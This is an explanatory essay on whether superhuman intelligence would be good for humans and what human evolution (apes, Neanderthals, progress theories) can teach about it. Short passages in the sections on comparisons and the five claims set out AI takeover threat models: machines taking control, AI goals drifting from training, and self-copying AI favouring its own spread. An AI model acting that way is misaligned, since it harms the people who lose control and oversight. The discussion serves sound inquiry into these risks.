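# Intelligence beyond humanity: would it be good or bad for humans, and what can human evolution tell us?

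## What is being compared when people compare future intelligence with human evolution?

Humans evolved from less intelligent apes. Some of their close relatives, such as chimpanzees and gorillas, are still alive, while others, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Many writers use this history as a model for what might happen if something more intelligent than humans came to exist. In its simplest form, the comparison is that a future intelligence would be to humans as humans are to some earlier or related species. This is an argument by analogy. Philosophers who study such arguments call the known case (here human evolution) the source and the unknown case (here the future intelligence) the target.

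Writers use the comparison for quite different purposes. Transhumanism is a movement that hopes to overcome human limits through technology, and the philosopher Bostrom (2003), setting out its aims, describes people who long to be as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates. According to Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that minds greater than ours would end human dominion of the planet, and thought the rise of humankind was the best available analogy for such an event. *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, an essay on the website Edge, asks whether Homo sapiens will be the dominant intelligence on earth in a thousand years or "a historical footnote". It considers the first incredibly unlikely, and then asks whether the second would be so bad.

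The comparison between future intelligence and human evolution can support hope as easily as warning, so it must be underspecified. It leaves open what kind of being the future intelligence would be and which relationship from the human past is the point of comparison.

### What might come after humans

After enough generations of ordinary reproduction, people might have descendants who no longer count as Homo sapiens. People might also alter themselves through genetic engineering, brain implants, or uploading, which means running a copy of someone's mind on a computer. Or they might build machines that far exceed humans in almost every kind of intellectual task, usually called superintelligence. Bostrom calls both altered people and machines "posthuman" if their basic capacities go so far beyond ours that they are no longer unambiguously human. He cautions that the term does not imply that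 there are no humans any more, which many later writers forget.

Roden, a philosopher, goes further and treats all of these beings as descendants. In what he calls "wide descent," an artificial intelligence that people make comes out of human activity just as a child does, only with more technology in between. He argues that a strictly biological notion of descent would leave out some of the many borderline cases, such as cloning, artificial genes and copied minds. He also argues that technology has already helped make humans what they are. Dairy farming, which he dates to around 10,000 BC, made genes for digesting milk in adulthood an advantage, so farmers unintentionally changed their descendants' bodies.

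Roden also writes of "alteration" rather than "enhancement", since a successor might lose capacities as well as gain them. He imagines beings who share rich, wordless thoughts so directly that they no longer need language and eventually stop having beliefs that a sentence can express. It is hard to say whether this would be an improvement, and his definition leaves the question open.

Wide descent is a useful category, but it covers both biological descendants and machines, which differ in important ways. Biological grandchildren inherit genes, and with them many of their grandparents' needs and feelings, while a machine has whatever its builders manage to put into it. Researchers use the term "alignment" for a match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want, and somebody has to achieve that match. The timing also differs, because children take over as their parents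 die, which every generation expects, while machines would exist alongside the people who made them.

### Ancestors, living relatives and vanished ones

Biologists picture common descent as a branching tree, and Gregory's *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* (2008) explains how to read one. The tips of the twigs are species alive today. Each fork stands for a population that split into two lines, which then changed independently. The more recently the lines leading to two species split, the more closely the species are related. Living species are related much like cousins, who descend from a shared grandparent and not from each other.

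Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about 5 to 7 million years ago and was neither human nor chimpanzee, so humans did not evolve from any living ape. The gorilla line had already separated, which makes gorillas equally close relatives of both. Chimpanzees are not an earlier stage of humanity either, since their line has been evolving for as long as ours since the split. Gregory observes that even people who accept the evolutionary tree tend to see a main line leading to humans, with every other species on a side branch. This impression comes largely from how the tree is drawn. Rotating a few forks doesn't change which species share which ancestors, but if more kinds of fish are also added, the perch can look like the goal of vertebrate evolution.

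In this report, a forebear is a species from which humans descend, such as an early member of the genus Homo. A sister lineage is one that shares an ancestor with humans but, for the most part, did not lead to them. Biologists often reserve "sister" for the closest relatives, but this report uses it more loosely. Some sister lineages are alive, like the gorillas, and others are extinct, like the Neanderthals. Future intelligence can therefore be compared with humans in three ways, based on their relation to their forebears, to living sister lineages, or to extinct ones, and these comparisons suggest different futures.

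Suppose that the future intelligence descends from humans as we descended from an early Homo population. That population gradually evolved into modern humans over many generations, and no rival had to displace it. On this model, humanity itself becomes the future intelligence, and it is not obvious that anyone is worse off as a result.

Comparing future humans to gorillas suggests a different outcome, in which people survive but are not in charge. Gorillas did not turn into humans and have not died out, but their survival depends heavily on what humans decide. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep control alongside much more intelligent machines.

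The Neanderthal comparison suggests a worse outcome. The Edge essay cites violent suppression, which "we presumably did" to the Neanderthals, and allows that a superintelligence could remove humans just as unpleasantly. The analogy is only as good as the account of how the Neanderthals disappeared, and "presumably" marks that account as an assumption. The essay then describes a friendlier prospect, in which people and machines merge into one connected brain. Whether or not that is plausible, the Neanderthal comparison doesn't support it.

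These examples involve a distinction between a lineage that changes and one that another lineage displaces. A species can disappear from the fossil record because all its members died, or because its descendants changed so much that palaeontologists gave the later ones a new name. Biologists call the second case pseudoextinction. *Evolutionary species and chronospecies*, a university teaching page by Carr, illustrates it with a single line that passes from form a to form b. Form a no longer exists, but its descendants live on as form b.

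Frozen Evolution's *Pseudoextinction* describes such cases as rather rare in most groups of organisms, and Gregory writes that new species mostly arise by branching. The boundary can also be unclear. Frozen Evolution points out elsewhere that if a species has several separate populations, one may change into the new form while the others die out unchanged at about the same time.

This weakens the comforting idea that humanity will simply turn into whatever comes next. Slow biological change might happen that way. With deliberate alteration, the blurred case looks more likely, because some people would take it up while others could not or would not, and the unaltered would then live beside their altered relatives. Machines would not be a changed human population in any biological sense. They would be at most a new branch on the evolutionary tree, which could coexist with the human branch or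 displace it.

### The conditions for natural selection

The tree shows who descends from whom. Natural selection is one of the processes that produced it. A population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more young. The young inherit the long legs, which become common over many generations.

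Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the process to three conditions:

- variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour;
- differential reproduction: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates;
- heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will change while these conditions hold. The conditions are not limited to genes or even to living things, and inheritance could be cultural. Competition for scarce resources is also unnecessary. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still become more common.

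Which variant is fitter depends on its surroundings, as in a test-tube experiment Lewontin describes. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) with an enzyme that copies it, and found that miscopied molecules sometimes outgrew the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. In an hour of unchecked growth, the mutant would double 30 times and the original fewer than 15, so the mutant would multiply roughly 40,000 times as much as the original. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

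Lewontin's conditions are a good guide but not a perfect definition. According to the encyclopedia article, a population can change even when its variants leave the same average number of offspring, if they do so at different speeds, and a population at a stable balance can meet the conditions without changing. The conditions are still general enough that we can ask whether AI systems, too, could come under selection. When a breeder decides which dogs or wheat may reproduce, biologists call it artificial selection. It plays a large part in domestication, the wider process that adapts wild species to life with humans.

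### How to judge an analogy

In every analogical argument, the source resembles the target in some known ways and has a further feature, from which we infer that the target probably, or at least plausibly, has that feature or something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) notes that nobody has found an acceptable formal rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones.

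Counting the resemblances between future intelligence and human evolution is not enough to show that what holds for one holds for the other. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but no one concludes from this that congruent line segments do.

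A resemblance can even count against the conclusion of an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But it was probably a better place for life then, because cold hinders life.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting out the two cases in an analogy as parallel columns. Each row shows a similarity or difference between the cases, and each column shows the connections within one case. She required the connections in the source column to be causal, and she rejected any analogy if the target was known to lack the source's essential causal features. She also required the similarities to be observable, which is too narrow according to the encyclopedia article, since mathematicians get good results from purely structural analogies.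 The causal requirement may also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that lightning would also be drawn to metal points, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and this one.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account keeps the sound parts of Hesse's and loosens its other requirements. In his account, an argument by analogy needs a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the known similarities and the feature being inferred in the target. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it.

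In practice, testing the comparison means listing the known similarities and differences, along with the unknowns, and then asking two questions. The first is whether the similarities caused the outcome in human evolution. The second is whether any of the differences would stop them from causing the same outcome with future intelligence.

The Edge essay, for example, claims that humans took over the planet because they can model the future and act to bring about the future they want. If that is right, it hardly matters that a computer has no hands or children, as long as it can model the future and act on the result. One known difference is that people design machines on purpose, whereas apes did not design humans. It is not known whether a machine would want anything for itself. The difference in design does little to weaken the claim that such a machine would be powerful. But designing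 the machine could be what allows people to keep control of it, or it could turn out not to help.

Whether an analogy is good enough also depends on how strong a conclusion the writer wants. An analogy may show that an idea deserves investigation without showing that it is likely. Darwin argued from the work of breeders to selection in nature, and wrote that the analogy, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". He then looked for facts that it could explain.

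### Five claims from one history

Writers have drawn at least five separate claims about future intelligence from human evolution:

- Loss of control: humans control the world through their intelligence, so more intelligent machines could take that control from them.
- Sudden gains in ability: human powers shot ahead of those of other apes, so an AI's powers might leap in the same way.
- Goals that drift from the training target: natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people pursue much else, so an AI might likewise come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.
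- Selfishness through selection: if AI systems copy themselves with heritable variation, the ones that put their own spread first may become the most common.
- Rightful succession: humans took over from less intelligent forebears, and more intelligent beings may properly take over from humans.

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, a long case for worrying about advanced AI, calls the loss-of-control claim the second species argument. Ngo fears that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He concedes that the development of AI and the evolution of human intelligence "aren't fully analogous", but defends the comparison by arguing that humans are the best example of general intelligence we have.

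Some of the five claims could be true and others false, because they draw on different parts of evolutionary history. The claim about loss of control depends on comparing humans with a sister lineage that lives, or once lived, beside them, while the claim about rightful succession depends on comparing humans with their ancestors. The claim about drifting goals compares the training of an AI with natural selection, rather than one species with another. The claim about selfishness is hardly an analogy. It is a prediction that machines will come to meet Lewontin's three conditions, which could be true however little machines resemble apes.

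## Does evolution lead upward, and past humans?

The idea that some beings stand above humans as humans stand above apes is older than the theory of evolution. European thinkers long arranged everything in a chain of being, which ran from stones through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. In his *Essay on Man* (1733–34), the poet Alexander Pope imagined superior beings watching Isaac Newton work out the laws of nature. They admired him, and "shew'd a Newton as we shew an ape". Pope meant this as a lesson in humility. The superior beings were neither a threat to humans nor something humans could become, because every kind of being had a fixed place in the chain.

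Bowler (2021), in *Ladders and Trees*, writes that early ideas of evolution drew on the chain of being and made humanity the goal of the climb, and that Darwinism introduced the branching tree. But the idea of a ladder survived. People who believe that life has climbed from rung to rung can easily suppose that there are rungs above humans.

### Humans as a stage on the way

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, which began with the lever and had already produced the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He describes watches as descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and says usefulness to people does for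 machines what natural selection does for animals. He also finds remnants of old organs in some machines, such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which once kept the hot bowl off the table.

"We are ourselves creating our own successors," Butler writes, and at first he is cheerful about it. He says people will become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and will probably live better than they do now, since the machines will need them as builders, feeders and physicians. But he grants that machines may one day reproduce without help, which would remove their reason to treat people well. He ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. The comedy makes it hard to tell how much of this he believed. He was not the only writer to take up the subject. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds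 at least three authors in the twenty years after 1860 who wrote at length about evolving, self-reproducing machines and what they might mean for humankind.

The best-known comparison with apes is Nietzsche's. The prophet in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883) calls the ape "a laughing-stock, a thing of shame" to man, and says man will be the same to the overman, a higher type who creates his own values. He adds that man is great because he is "a bridge and not a goal". This view is liberating for those who cross the bridge but somewhat demeaning to everyone else. Nietzsche was not forecasting a new species, however. In *Ecce Homo* he mocked the scholars who suspected him of Darwinism because he used the word "overman", and in *The Antichrist* he wrote that he was not asking what should succeed humanity among living things. Writers who cite him in support of biological or mechanical successors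 use his image without his doctrine.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, thought evolution had a destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, he describes matter giving rise to life and life to thought. Human minds then gradually form a layer of thought around the Earth, the "noosphere", which converges on union with God at the "Omega Point". He calls humanity "the arrow pointing the way to the final unification of the world". His reading is the most hopeful of all, and in it no rival takes humanity's place.

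Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years. The Third Men create a species of enormous brains, which come to rule their makers and experiment on them. The brains then find that intellect alone has limits, and design another species to succeed them. Stapledon does not describe a steady ascent. Much of this history is horrible, and some of humanity's descendants sink back into animal life. Yet one of the last humans, waiting for extinction on Neptune, says "It is very good to have been man," though in the novel this long view does not cancel the suffering.

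Stapledon could put his successors to humanity millions of years away, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, observed that science-fiction writers were becoming less able to do so. He expected a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each variant has to be tested in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from "the lower animals".

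Vinge finds this both frightening and attractive. Human extinction is possible, and he suggests it may not be the worst outcome, given how people treat animals. In the best case, humans become their own successors and treat those who remain unaltered kindly. Even then, he hesitates to call the result good, because he thinks our idea of good and evil assumes separate and fairly stable minds, and the new minds might copy and merge parts of themselves.

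The idea that evolution has a direction is central to Teilhard's argument, but Butler and Vinge do not need it. They argue that people keep improving their machines because better machines are useful and because rivals will build them otherwise.

### Midgley on the escalator

The philosopher Mary Midgley called the belief that evolution leads upward the "escalator fallacy". Books & Culture quotes her description of it as the view that evolution is "a steady, linear upward movement, a single inexorable process of improvement". In *Evolution as a Religion*, Midgley (1987) traces the idea to the French naturalist Lamarck and the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and complains that scientists still present it as if it were part of Darwin's theory.

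Her main example is the molecular biologist William Day, who ended an otherwise sober 1979 book on the chemical origins of life by predicting that humanity will split into types with different mental abilities. From these, he wrote, a new species called "Omega man" will emerge, as far beyond our imagination as our world was beyond that of the first complex cells. Day argued that the great steps in evolution have come at shorter and shorter intervals, so the next might take fewer than 10,000 years. He concluded that "Man will make him", because natural selection is too slow to produce a new species in that time.

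Midgley replies that Darwin's theory contains no such law. In the theory, species branch like a bush or a seaweed, and lineages can stay the same or become simpler as readily as they grow more complex. It gives no reason to treat intelligence as the purpose of evolution. She finds Day's argument from shrinking intervals "amazingly thin", and thinks his confidence comes from a wish for the climb to continue, so that genetic engineers must carry humanity upward when natural selection cannot.

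It is less clear whether she is right about Darwin himself. She quotes his statement that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists". The philosopher Anthony O'Hear objects that she absolves him too easily, and points to *The Descent of Man*. Darwin also wrote near the end of the *Origin* that bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection". Darwin's occasional hopes for progress don't help Day, whose argument depends on the theory itself supporting an escalator.

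Some of Midgley's other objections work better against breeding a superman than against building a machine. She says the project is far too slow because people "take twenty years to grow up", but machines need not take that long. She also doubts that the lesser can design the greater, and asks whether a child could invent an adult. This must be wrong about skill, since programmers who could never beat a chess champion have written programs that did, but the objection is stronger when applied to character. We know what faults to expect in a superman designed by people of an earlier century, and ours would have faults we do not notice. She also asks whether the designers should aim for a "superbeethoven" or a "superbuddha", and designers of machines face much the same problem of choosing an ideal.

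### A random walk beside a wall

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), explains this increase without any drive toward complexity. Life began close to the lower limit of complexity, which he calls the "left wall", so any lineage whose complexity changed much had to become more complex.

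A small worked example shows how this happens. Suppose that 64 lineages all start at level 0, the lowest level of complexity at which anything can live. In each round, a lineage has a one in four chance of moving up a level and a one in four chance of moving down, and otherwise it stays where it is. A lineage at level 0 cannot move down, so it stays there instead. If the lineages divide exactly in these proportions, the numbers at each level are:

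| Round | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 48 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 35 | 21 | 7 | 1 | 0.59 |

In round 2, for instance, 12 of the 48 lineages at the wall, level 0, move up. Of the 16 at level 1, 4 fall back and 4 move up to level 2. The maximum and the average rise in every round, although a lineage away from the wall is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. The average rises only because lineages at level 0 can move up but not down, and without the wall it would stay at 0.

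The most common level never changes. If every lineage also splits in two each round, the number at level 0 grows from 64 to 280. This matches Gould's account of bacteria, which have remained the most common form of life throughout while their numbers grew. Life was almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its history, which would be surprising if evolution were heading toward complexity.

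The lineage that reaches level 3 is as likely to drop back as to rise, and over several rounds a lineage now at a lower level may overtake it. Gould makes the same point about the familiar sequence from jellyfish and trilobite to fish, dinosaur and human. These animals are distantly related and mostly not one another's ancestors. Even if something more complex than humans is bound to evolve eventually, it need not descend from humans.

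Biologists can look for signs that evolution drives complexity upward. *Evolutionary Trends* gives the biologist Daniel McShea's definitions: a trend is "driven" if the forces on the various lineages mostly push the same way, and "passive" if they push in different directions. A drive shared by all lineages should raise the minimum complexity as well as the maximum, but bacteria are still here, so the minimum for life as a whole has hardly moved. *Evolutionary Trends* also shows how a trend that is passive overall can contain driven trends within particular lineages. The first two studies that Gould could cite, on mammal vertebrae and ammonite shell patterns, found no preference for complexity. In computer simulations, however, *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) found that selection sometimes pushes complexity upward and under other conditions holds it steady.

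*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity* objects that on Gould's account organisms could wander into complexity without natural selection ever testing them. The title refers to his comparison with a drunk who staggers at random between a bar wall and a gutter, and so always ends up in the gutter. But Gould's argument doesn't require each step to be free of selection. Selection may favour complexity in one place and simplicity in another, as when a parasite living inside its host loses organs it no longer needs. If such pressures roughly balance across many lineages, the overall pattern will look like the one in the table. Another critic, in *Beware of Stephen J. Gould*, accuses him of deliberately portraying his fellow biologists as naive believers in progress. That complaint is about how he treated his colleagues and doesn't affect the arithmetic.

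Gould's argument removes the support that Day wanted from evolution, but it weakens Vinge's argument much less. Engineers try to make each machine more capable than the last, so machine intelligence could show a driven trend even if the trend in the history of life is mostly passive. How far the machine trend goes will depend on engineering and money, and we cannot determine it from the fossil record.

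### Would intelligence evolve again?

Gould also held that humans were a lucky accident. In his view, nothing like us would have appeared if our ancestors among the earliest relatives of vertebrates had died out, or if a large object from space had missed the Earth 65 million years ago. Simon Conway Morris disagrees. He is a palaeontologist who studied the same Canadian fossils that Gould made famous, and in *Life's Solution* (2003) he argues from convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar features. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, both have eyes built like a camera. Large brains and flexible problem-solving appeared separately in apes, in dolphins, and in crows and parrots. The last common ancestor of mammals and birds lived more than 300 million years ago and had nothing like the brain of a chimpanzee or a crow. This suggests that if the apes had died out,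 some other animal might well have become clever.

This is real evidence, and Gould's four accidents do not counter it. He shows that our particular ancestors might have failed, while Conway Morris argues that other lineages could have arrived somewhere similar. The repeated cases are not entirely independent, though. All these animals inherited nerve cells, and many of the genes that build brains and eyes, from a shared ancestor, so we can infer little from convergence about how likely those beginnings were. Only one lineage has gone on to develop writing and industry, and a single case is a poor guide to probability, particularly as no one could raise the question on a planet where it had never happened. Convergence makes large brains look fairly likely once there are complex animals. It also makes a technological species more plausible than Gould allowed, but hardly "inevitable", the word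 in Conway Morris's subtitle.

Even if intelligence was likely to evolve, that would not make it a form of progress or suggest a next step beyond humans. Several groups of crustaceans have independently evolved the flattened body of a crab, and fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, but few people would call either change progress. Repeated evolution shows that a feature's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in certain circumstances. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and it spreads where intelligence leads to more offspring than using that energy for something else would.

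### Many kinds of intelligence

Forecasts of higher beings usually assume that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejects this in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that no such scale could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unimpressive in most other ways. Kelly thinks of intelligence as a mixture of many abilities, and argues that no design can be the best at all of them because improving one means giving up something in another. On this view, future AIs would seem strange to us but would not be superior overall.

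Suppose one mind ranks above another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one. Then for most pairs of minds, neither ranks above the other. A human does not rank above a squirrel, for example, because the squirrel is better at remembering where it buried its acorns. Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" is not well defined until someone says which abilities count and how much.

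Power over an outcome may depend on only a few abilities. A chess program wins at chess without being able to hold a conversation. People who are bad at remembering where acorns are buried can still cut down the wood where a squirrel lives. Kelly himself notes that machines as a class outdo the human body in speed, lifting and precision, although no single machine can do everything an average person does. Farmers replaced their plough horses with tractors, even though tractors cannot jump fences or reproduce. A machine that threatened human control would likewise need to surpass people only in the abilities that decided the outcome, perhaps planning, persuasion and the design of new technology.

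The reply answers only part of the objection. Nobody knows exactly which abilities would be decisive, and a machine that lacked one of them might be easy to stop. Kelly's expectation that AIs would be specialised looks weaker now that single models can converse, write software and do advanced mathematics. But the claim that intelligence has many dimensions never depended on that expectation. The claim is strongest against people who assume that "higher" means better. A mind could be better than ours at getting what it wants and worse at kindness, or perhaps incapable of enjoying anything. Midgley says of cleverness that "in bad hands it is simply an added danger".

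### From "inevitable" to "good"

Even if evolution did lead from apes to humans and on to something more intelligent, it would not follow that anyone should be pleased. Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist and leading defender of Darwin, made this argument in an 1893 Oxford lecture, published as *Evolution and Ethics*. He said that knowing how our good and bad tendencies evolved gives us no new reason to prefer the good ones, since "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist".

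Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest organisms might be lichens and microscopic algae. They would have survived because they suited the conditions, but no one would call the result an improvement. Greater intelligence may seem a more attractive result, but that is because of what we value about intelligence, and the fact that it evolved gives us no further reason to think it good.

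Midgley argues that the prophets she criticises confuse predictions, which need evidence, with ideals, which need reasons of value. They treat their future as a duty because it is coming, and as certain to come because it is good. She compares this to "a duty to produce the inevitable". If Omega man is coming anyway, he does not need our help, and if he does need it, we may ask whether he deserves it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton claims that AI is the universe's next step. Even if he is right, we would need a separate argument about value to conclude that we should help bring it about.

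Whether evolution leads upward also depends on how we measure progress. In *On the Darwinian View of Progress* (London Review of Books, 1992), the economist Amartya Sen questions Darwin's habit of judging progress by the excellence of the species that evolution produces. One could instead judge it by how well the creatures live. By that standard, a succession of ever more capable species might not be progress if each lived worse than the last.

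Inevitability can still matter to what people ought to do, because there is no point in trying to prevent the inevitable. Vinge believed that competition would bring superhuman intelligence whatever governments decided, but he still thought people could influence the conditions in which it began. Huxley said that ethical progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process. His argument that nature is no guide to what is good doesn't quite support that, because it gives no reason to think that what nature produces is bad, and affection and sympathy evolved too. The following year he added a more careful comparison, with a garden. Left to itself, a garden would revert to wild plants, which are fitter than the gardener's flowers in that soil and climate, but this gives the gardener no reason to stop weeding.

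## What happened to the species humans evolved from and lived beside?

Arguments from human evolution tend to assume that other species lost out to humans because they were less intelligent. Evidence from palaeontology, genetics and conservation biology supports this better for some species than for others. It is surprisingly hard to establish for the Neanderthals, who are often cited as an example.

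### Forebears

*Homo erectus*, the best-known early member of our genus, appeared nearly two million years ago. It had a body much like ours and a brain about two-thirds the size of ours. It spread as far as Java, where its last known population lived a little over 100,000 years ago. Most researchers think humans descend from an African population of *Homo erectus* or something close to it, through intermediate forms they still argue about. The oldest fossils with recognisably modern faces are about 300,000 years old.

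*Homo erectus* probably evolved into later human species in Africa but died out in Java. Nobody knows why it died out there, but it seems to have done so before modern humans arrived.

Even our own ancestors belonged to more than one population. *Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on Neanderthal origins, notes that several studies trace all living people to lineages that had long been separate and came together a few hundred thousand years ago. In the simulations of *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026), populations in northern, central and southern Africa grew and shrank at different times. Some of these populations probably left few or no descendants.

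### Living apes

The date of the split between humans and chimpanzees is uncertain, partly because geneticists calculate it from DNA differences and a mutation rate they know only roughly. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* puts it at about 7 million years ago, with gorillas branching off about 9 million years ago and orangutans about 17 million.

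Great apes other than humans number well under a million in total, compared with more than 8 billion people. Conservation estimates from the 2010s put chimpanzees at roughly 170,000 to 300,000, bonobos at 15,000 to 20,000 or more, gorillas at a little over 300,000, and orangutans at about 120,000. These counts are rough because surveyors in dense forest mostly count sleeping nests and work out the number of animals from those.

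People hunt apes for meat and clear their forests for farms, timber, mines and palm oil. Ebola has also killed thousands of gorillas in central Africa. Ape populations recover slowly because a gorilla gives birth only about every four years and an orangutan every seven or eight. Mountain gorillas are a small exception to the decline. With armed guards and visiting vets, the population in the Virunga mountains grew from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 by 2016.

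Apes declined most steeply in roughly the last century, long after humans became more intelligent than they were. The two lines shared a continent for millions of years, and people with brains like ours have existed for at least 100,000. The steepest declines came with guns, roads and distant markets for forest products. No ape could have produced guns, roads or markets, so intelligence is part of the cause. But someone comparing human and gorilla brains 100,000 years ago could not have predicted when the declines would start.

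### Neanderthals and Denisovans

The ancestors of modern humans split from those of Neanderthals and Denisovans about 553,000 to 589,000 years ago, according to *Neanderthal and Denisovan Glutamate Dehydrogenase 2 Evolution and Clinical Significance*. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, though a few may have lasted longer in the Urals.

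Denisovans were eastern relatives of the Neanderthals. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* reports Denisovan DNA in Siberian cave sediments less than 80,000 years old. Denisovans also lived on the Tibetan Plateau. *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave* leaves open when and why they went extinct.

Neither Neanderthals nor Denisovans vanished entirely. Neanderthal DNA makes up 2–3 per cent of the genome of everyone whose ancestry is not African (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021, *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*). Different people carry different pieces, so humanity as a whole has kept much more of the Neanderthal genome than any one person has. Denisovan DNA makes up perhaps 3 to 5 per cent of the genomes of people in Papua New Guinea and much less in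 East Asia. *Jomon genomics reveal cold adaptation in Upper Paleolithic hunter-gatherers of eastern Eurasia* traces Denisovan DNA to several episodes of interbreeding.

The length of the inherited Neanderthal pieces shows when the interbreeding happened. Chromosomes swap segments in every generation, which shortens the pieces, so longer ones indicate a more recent Neanderthal ancestor. In *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans*, Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues (2012) applied this method to living Europeans and dated the last mixing to between 37,000 and 86,000 years ago, most likely between 47,000 and 65,000. Iasi and colleagues showed in simulations that the method gives a good average date but cannot show how long the mixing lasted unless it was very recent. Ancient genomes help because they come from people who lived closer to the event. In 2024 Iasi, working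 with another team, used them to date most of the mixing to between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago.

### Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

Researchers have blamed competition with modern humans, small numbers and inbreeding, climate, and absorption into the modern human population. These explanations can be combined.

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without a rival by simulating Neanderthal populations with no modern humans present. They used the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers so that the simulated Neanderthals were as capable as modern humans. They started with populations of between 50 and 5,000 and ran each 10,000-year simulation ten times, letting births, deaths and the sex of each child vary by chance.

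With no further handicap, these populations grew by about 0.8 per cent a year. The researchers then added the Allee effect, which is the trouble that members of a sparse population have in finding mates and helpers. In their model, the share of females who give birth in a year is

E = E₀ × N / (N + A)

where N is the size of the population, E₀ is the share who would give birth if company were never short, and A is the strength of the effect. They set E₀ at 0.33, which means one birth every three years. A population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs once A reached 301. The share giving birth is then 0.33 × 1,000/1,301, or about 0.25, which means one birth every four years. Average intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the difference between survival and extinction was well within the ordinary human range. Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of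 50.

The model shows that Neanderthals could have died out without a cleverer rival, but not that they did, since nobody has measured A for Neanderthals. The timing is also hard to explain. Neanderthals had lived in small numbers since about 400,000 years ago, and if small numbers were enough to wipe them out within 10,000 years, they should have died out much sooner. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can last a long time and then have a run of bad luck. They add that modern humans who settled between Neanderthal groups would have cut them off from one another. The second reply is better, because bad luck alone doesn't explain why Neanderthals died out just after modern humans arrived.

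New genetic evidence counts against a slow decline through inbreeding. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, studied DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France not long before Neanderthals went extinct. Their best-preserved genome had no trace of the recent mating between close relatives that earlier researchers had found in Siberian Neanderthals. Harmful mutations had not built up over time either. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, says in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) that this population "does not seem to be dying out". Neanderthals had low genetic diversity throughout, which may have made them less healthy, but this weakness was not getting worse, so it does not explain why they disappeared when they did.

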